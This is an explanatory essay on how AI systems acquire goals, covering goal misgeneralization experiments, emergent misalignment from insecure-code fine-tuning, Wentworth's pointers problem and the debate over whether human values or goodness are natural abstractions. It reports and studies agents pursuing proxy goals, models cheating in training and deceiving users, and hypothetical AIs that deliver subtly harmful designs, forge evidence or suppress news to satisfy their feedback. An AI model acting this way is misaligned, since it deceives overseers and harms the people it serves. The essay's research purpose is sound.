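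They also tested a game in which an agent earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The agents had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than just to open chests, much as natural selection made animals fear heights and enjoy food.

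Chance can also affect which goal an agent learns. In a third game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents preferred the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They found that agents could develop different preferences when only the random seed changed, which is the number that sets a network's starting connections and other chance events in training. Two civilizations could therefore build machines with different goals even if they used the same design, training levels and reward.

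In language models, small differences in training data can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. The same training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, but only the first set is consistent with an assistant trying to harm its user. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

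More varied training reduces this ambiguity, just as a wider range of physical systems left Fu and colleagues' networks with fewer workable theories. But the physical theories had to fit facts that would be the same for any civilization, while the goals have to fit a reward that designers chose. With enough variety, CoinRun agents will reliably pursue the coin, but they would avoid coins just as reliably if their designers rewarded that instead.

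### What a cleaner test would need

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could divide human writing into collections that overlap as little as possible, perhaps by language and period, and pretrain a model on each. If they then gave all the models the same post-training, any remaining differences in values would have to come from the text or from chance. Using the same text with different post-training would show how much the models' values depend on the developer. Training each combination with several random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

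All of these models would still learn from humans, and nobody has writing by another species to train them on instead. Simulated worlds might be the best substitute. Separate teams could each build a world with its own physics, resources and ways for agents to interact, and train agents there from scratch, without human text. The teams would need to use different network designs and vary the rewards independently of the worlds.

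The teams would also have to measure goals through choices with real consequences for the agents, in situations where different goals would lead to different actions, as they do when the coin moves. Most agents would probably gather energy in any world where it was scarce, whatever else they wanted. To find out whether agents had come to want energy for its own sake, the teams could give them more than they could ever use and watch whether they kept collecting it, as in the experiment with the keys.

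## How goals attach to things in the world

A value pointer is whatever links an agent's goals to one concept rather than another. Any capable agent has many concepts, and it can use most of them to predict what will happen without wanting the things they stand for. The agents that kept collecting useless keys, for example, could also recognize and open chests, but they came to want the keys.

An alien could learn from talking with us exactly what people mean by "happiness", and tell happy people from unhappy ones as well as we can, without caring which they were. People can also understand a concept without adopting it as a goal. A commenter under Kulveit's essay observes that we have the concepts of egoism and altruism, although our instincts make us neither complete egoists nor complete altruists.

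Wentworth describes an AI whose only goal is for a person to press a button as often as possible. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means by a good generator. But because its goal is only to get the button pressed, it may still hand over a design with side effects that nobody is likely to notice until afterward.

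### Wanting what we can't observe

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that it is hard even to define what an agent's goals are about. Our eyes receive light and our ears receive vibrations, but we rarely want a particular pattern of light. We want things like trees, cars and happy friends, which we infer from what we see and hear. These are latent variables. In the standard theory of choice, an agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

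E[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

which is the average utility *u* that the agent expects if it takes that action. *X* stands for the variables in the agent's own world model, and most of them are latent.

The agent cares about the true values of these variables, not its estimates of them. Suppose someone's friend went missing ten years ago. Let *u* be 10 if the friend is living happily and 0 otherwise. If the person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the friend is living happily, the expected utility is 6. The true utility is either 10 or 0, and the person may never find out which. A forged letter from the friend could raise the person's estimate to 90 percent and the expected utility to 9, but it would not change the friend's life. A machine that aimed to raise the estimate would forge the letter, but the person wants the friend to be living happily.

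People also care about things they never estimate. Someone may want a stranger in Mumbai to be happy without ever thinking about that stranger, because choosing between two actions requires considering only what differs between them. An observer therefore can't tell from someone's choices how much they value people whom those choices don't affect.

Some latent variables may not refer to anything. If someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do, since there are no ghosts. Trees don't raise this difficulty, because even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one helps to predict others.

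The pointers problem is to work out what the latent variables in an agent's model correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that wants to help a person inherits that person's mistakes if it uses their world model, but the things they care about may not exist in a better model.

### Learning to hide a genocide

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The scores in this table are invented.

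| World | Score based on the pictures | Score if the person knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide | 9 | 9 |
| Genocide, with mass graves on the news | 2 | 1 |
| Genocide that nobody reports | 9 | 1 |

The AI sees only the middle column, which fits a simple rule that mass graves on the news are bad. It therefore concludes that the person prefers genocides to go unreported. If keeping a massacre out of the news is easier than preventing it, a powerful AI that follows this rule will suppress the news.

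The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. But the person would have to predict the effects of each action, which may be far more than they can do. Some actions might not fit into their world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's.

### Five problems with one name

Demski's follow-up (2021), also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates several difficulties that people tend to confuse.

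| Problem | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what their judgement would be if they could. |
| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need a short specification that leads an AI to learn the rest. |
| Identifiability | Different values can explain the same behaviour. |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI's world model may not contain the things people care about. |
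| Manipulation | An AI with the goal of satisfying people's values could change those values to make them easier to satisfy. |

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong showing that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this identifiability problem, because it doesn't rule out the second interpretation. People often guess correctly what others want, so they must start with some assumptions about what people are like, which an alien observer might not share.

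Demski thinks Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch, and uses depression as an example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, although we talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition. An AI might understand all the links between these problems but have no variable for depression, while people can think of depression only as one thing. The AI should not settle for convincing people that they have recovered, and it would be less effective if it adopted their cruder model.

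Demski suggests that the AI should use models that people believe track what they care about. Patients may trust an expert psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can, even though they and the psychiatrist understand depression differently. People could trust an AI in the same way, provided they had good reason to think it wasn't fooling them.

Knowing what to do is harder when a concept turns out to refer to nothing. Demski imagines a society whose people try to please their ancestors' ghosts, and who explain honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives as ways to please them. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep all these values, some of them or none. A commenter replied that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so people would go on protecting their families. This seems right for values with several sources. But two civilizations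 that gave up the same false belief could keep different parts of the morality they had based on it.

### What genes can specify

Animals have working value pointers, so evolution must have found some way to create them. It isn't obvious how, because people learn most of their concepts after birth, and their genes can't specify which neurons will represent them.

Alex Turner compares this with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of "tree" during training, but the engineer can't write a program beforehand that reads it, because he doesn't know where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. They can't specify a circuit that makes us afraid when we think about death, or one that detects thoughts about our family or somebody's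 higher status. They can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

Turner argues against the idea that an innate circuit could find the concept of a person because every brain stores it in roughly the same place relative to simpler visual concepts. The brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would connect to the wrong place. Blind people care about others too, so their concern must have another source. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

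Some critics think genes could specify a concept by its properties, without specifying where the brain stores it. For example, death often follows serious illness and stops a rival from doing anything, and an innate circuit might search for the learned concept that best fits a few such clues. But adults often have to teach children that death is bad and is not just a long sleep, which would be surprising if the fear of death were innate.

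Another critic argued that the brain learns many concepts partly by predicting signals from the body, so those concepts are connected to older circuits from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the circuits for fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these connections give genes access to abstract concepts.

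### From crude cues to learned concepts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds the world model from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genes specify its circuits.

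Fear of spiders shows how the two interact. The steering subsystem contains a crude detector for small, skittering things. It reacts to harmless centipedes and may miss a venomous spider that sits still. When the detector fires, it triggers alarm and draws attention to the spider. A separate predictor then learns which concepts in the world model are active during the alarm. Eventually the concept "spider" alone can set off the predictor, so a person becomes nervous on hearing that a spider is behind them, even though the detector has not fired.

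A commenter objected that someone who saw a spider land on an exercise bike would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that they would, but only very slightly, and expected the fear to fade after they saw a few bikes without spiders.

The same mechanism could explain why goslings follow their mothers. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes how a gosling becomes attached to an object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a predictor to recognize the object during those three hours, and that the predictor then stops learning. The brain then rewards the gosling for staying near whatever the predictor recognizes. Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch and hasn't studied the research on imprinting in depth.

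Caring about other people's feelings is harder to explain, because we can't sense those feelings directly. Byrnes thinks a predictor learns to recognize concepts such as happiness while a person is paying attention to their own feelings, because it can then check its predictions against signals from the body. When the person notices somebody else, a reflex briefly shifts their attention away from their own body, and the predictor responds to how the other person seems to feel. The predictor doesn't learn at these moments, so it keeps responding to other people's feelings even when its response doesn't match the person's own body. Other innate circuits can turn its signal into compassion, envy or spite.

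This would be a specific version of the shared machinery that Soares suspects is behind human empathy. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but considers his explanations of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best.

### Which part would recur?

If Byrnes is right, the general method is a good candidate for convergence. Both natural selection and engineers have to set up a learner before it has formed its concepts, so they can use only signals available from the start. Simple signals that train the rest of the system are an obvious solution. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* suggests that humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms but different rewards, such as high status for humans and burying nuts for squirrels. AI developers also use rewards to steer learners, though this is not an independent case. Asterisk's *The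 Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says that progress in deep learning prompted the idea that evolution had built many specialized training signals into the brain.

The cues look much more accidental, since they only had to be good enough to pick out a mother or a dangerous spider in the conditions where a species evolved. They also account for only a small part of what an adult wants. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions.

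Different cues can still lead to the same goal. A gosling that recognized its mother by her call and another that recognized her by her outline would both normally follow her, because few other things near a nest fit either cue. An accidental cue is therefore likely to produce an accidental goal only if several concepts fit it about equally well. So if human values, or goodness, are natural abstractions, even clumsy training might attach an AI's goals to the right concept.

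### Are human values a natural abstraction?

Wentworth describes this hopeful possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody would know how to pick the values out. Neural networks often represent complicated things much more simply. In some, a single neuron or direction of activity corresponds to "tree". People have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a network that learns to predict people might represent their values simply too. Developers could then train it with imperfect feedback about what people want, and relying on its existing concept of human values might be the easiest way for it to do well.

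Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that training would attach an AI's goals to that representation, or about 10 percent overall. For this to happen, the feedback would have to be accurate enough to favour human values over other concepts, but too noisy for the AI to learn exactly how people produce it. If the AI could learn that, "what the raters will approve of" would fit the feedback better than "what people value".

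In a later comment, Wentworth distinguished the things people care about from their values. Wentworth said that the 70 percent was meant for the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, although the essay refers to values, and raised the figure to at least 85 percent. Wentworth was less sure that the values themselves are natural, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures, and gave no number for that claim. Two people, or two civilizations, may share the concepts of liberty and safety but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

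In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to have deeply alien concepts, at least where it matters. An AI could not reliably follow instructions if human concepts had no faithful translation into its own. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that fitted its own concept of "human" and used fewer resources. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right about this, and thinks a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable if he is.

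Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons. He expects less agreement about concepts related to action, and the least about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that has nothing like effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". He considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter noted that many of them concern people's own experiences, such as pain and delight, or control over their own future.

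*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts almost the opposite about physics, that advanced AIs will replace our fundamental theories as we replaced those of the ancient Greeks. It predicts that they will keep everyday concepts such as dogs and tables. It also warns that an AI might revise its world model so radically that it no longer believed in human beings, and that its goals about them could then fail in unpredictable ways.

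A commenter argued that AIs will have a concept of human values, even if those values are reflective, because an AI has to model what people want to predict them accurately. This argument is good when applied to AIs that learn from people, but it gives no reason to expect an isolated civilization to develop the concept.

### Have language models found goodness?

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the researcher davidad argues that language models grasped a natural concept of goodness sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In davidad's view, models gain strategic ability most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. Vals writes in *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* that davidad now thinks scaled-up language models would be unlikely to kill everyone.

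Gabriel Alfour, the other participant in the dialogue, thinks neither people nor models have discovered such a concept. He argues that if morality were like calculating integrals, we would have a standard definition and reliable solutions to whole classes of moral problems. davidad replies that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined the integral, and that the rights to life and property may be similar early successes.

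The evidence is weak on both sides. davidad regained confidence largely through conversations with language models, but Alfour argues that such conversations also change the user's judgement. Alfour finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Both agree that models often deceive users, but davidad thinks this shows only that the models don't reliably act on the concept they have. That may be true, but it makes davidad's claim harder to test, because bad behaviour no longer counts strongly against it.

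davidad does make one prediction that we can check, which is that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will largely have dissolved by 2032. Alfour would want to see widely accepted solutions to problems such as abortion, prison and large-scale coordination. Even that would tell us little about aliens, because language models learn about morality from human writing.

### Pointing an AI at a concept it already has

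Kulveit worries that human and AI concepts of goodness could diverge under strong optimization. This could happen even if the two almost always agree. Suppose we score a million plans from −100 to 100 by how good they are. An AI's scores are almost identical to ours for all but one plan, which we score at −100 and the AI scores at 100. If we checked a thousand plans at random, we would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding the disagreement. But if no other plan scores above 90, an AI that searches all million for the one it scores highest will always choose the plan we scored at −100.

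The consequences for alignment depend on what kind of concept the AI has.

| What the AI has | What happens if we point its goals at it |
|---|---|
| A natural concept of goodness | This could work well even when the AI optimizes strongly. |
| A concept that matches ours only under narrow conditions | This may look successful until the AI optimizes strongly or its training changes. |
| Shared concepts of what people care about, but not of how they weigh those things | The AI can understand the ingredients, but people still have to specify the trade-offs. |
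| No faithful translation of human concepts | This fails, unless some other safe goal is natural enough to translate. |

These possibilities also call for different policies. If goodness is natural, Kulveit thinks the case for eventually handing decisions to AIs is stronger, and further training by people might even replace an AI's good values with narrower ones. If the match is fragile, further reinforcement learning becomes more dangerous, and so does letting a model such as Claude Opus 3 work out an improved version of its own values.

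Even if an AI has the right concept, developers still have to connect its goals to that concept. Unlike natural selection, they can inspect a network after it has learned its concepts. Wentworth hopes they could find a simple representation of human values this way, but warns that we may not recognize it, since we don't yet know what kind of thing to look for. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably give an AI any goal its developers choose, even when it has a suitable concept.

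Feedback on behaviour can't show whether an AI has learned the intended goal. Demski points out that an AI that has instead learned to predict the feedback can give the same answers in training. The two AIs' answers differ when the people giving feedback approve of something that is bad for them, and in those cases they will reward the wrong answer.
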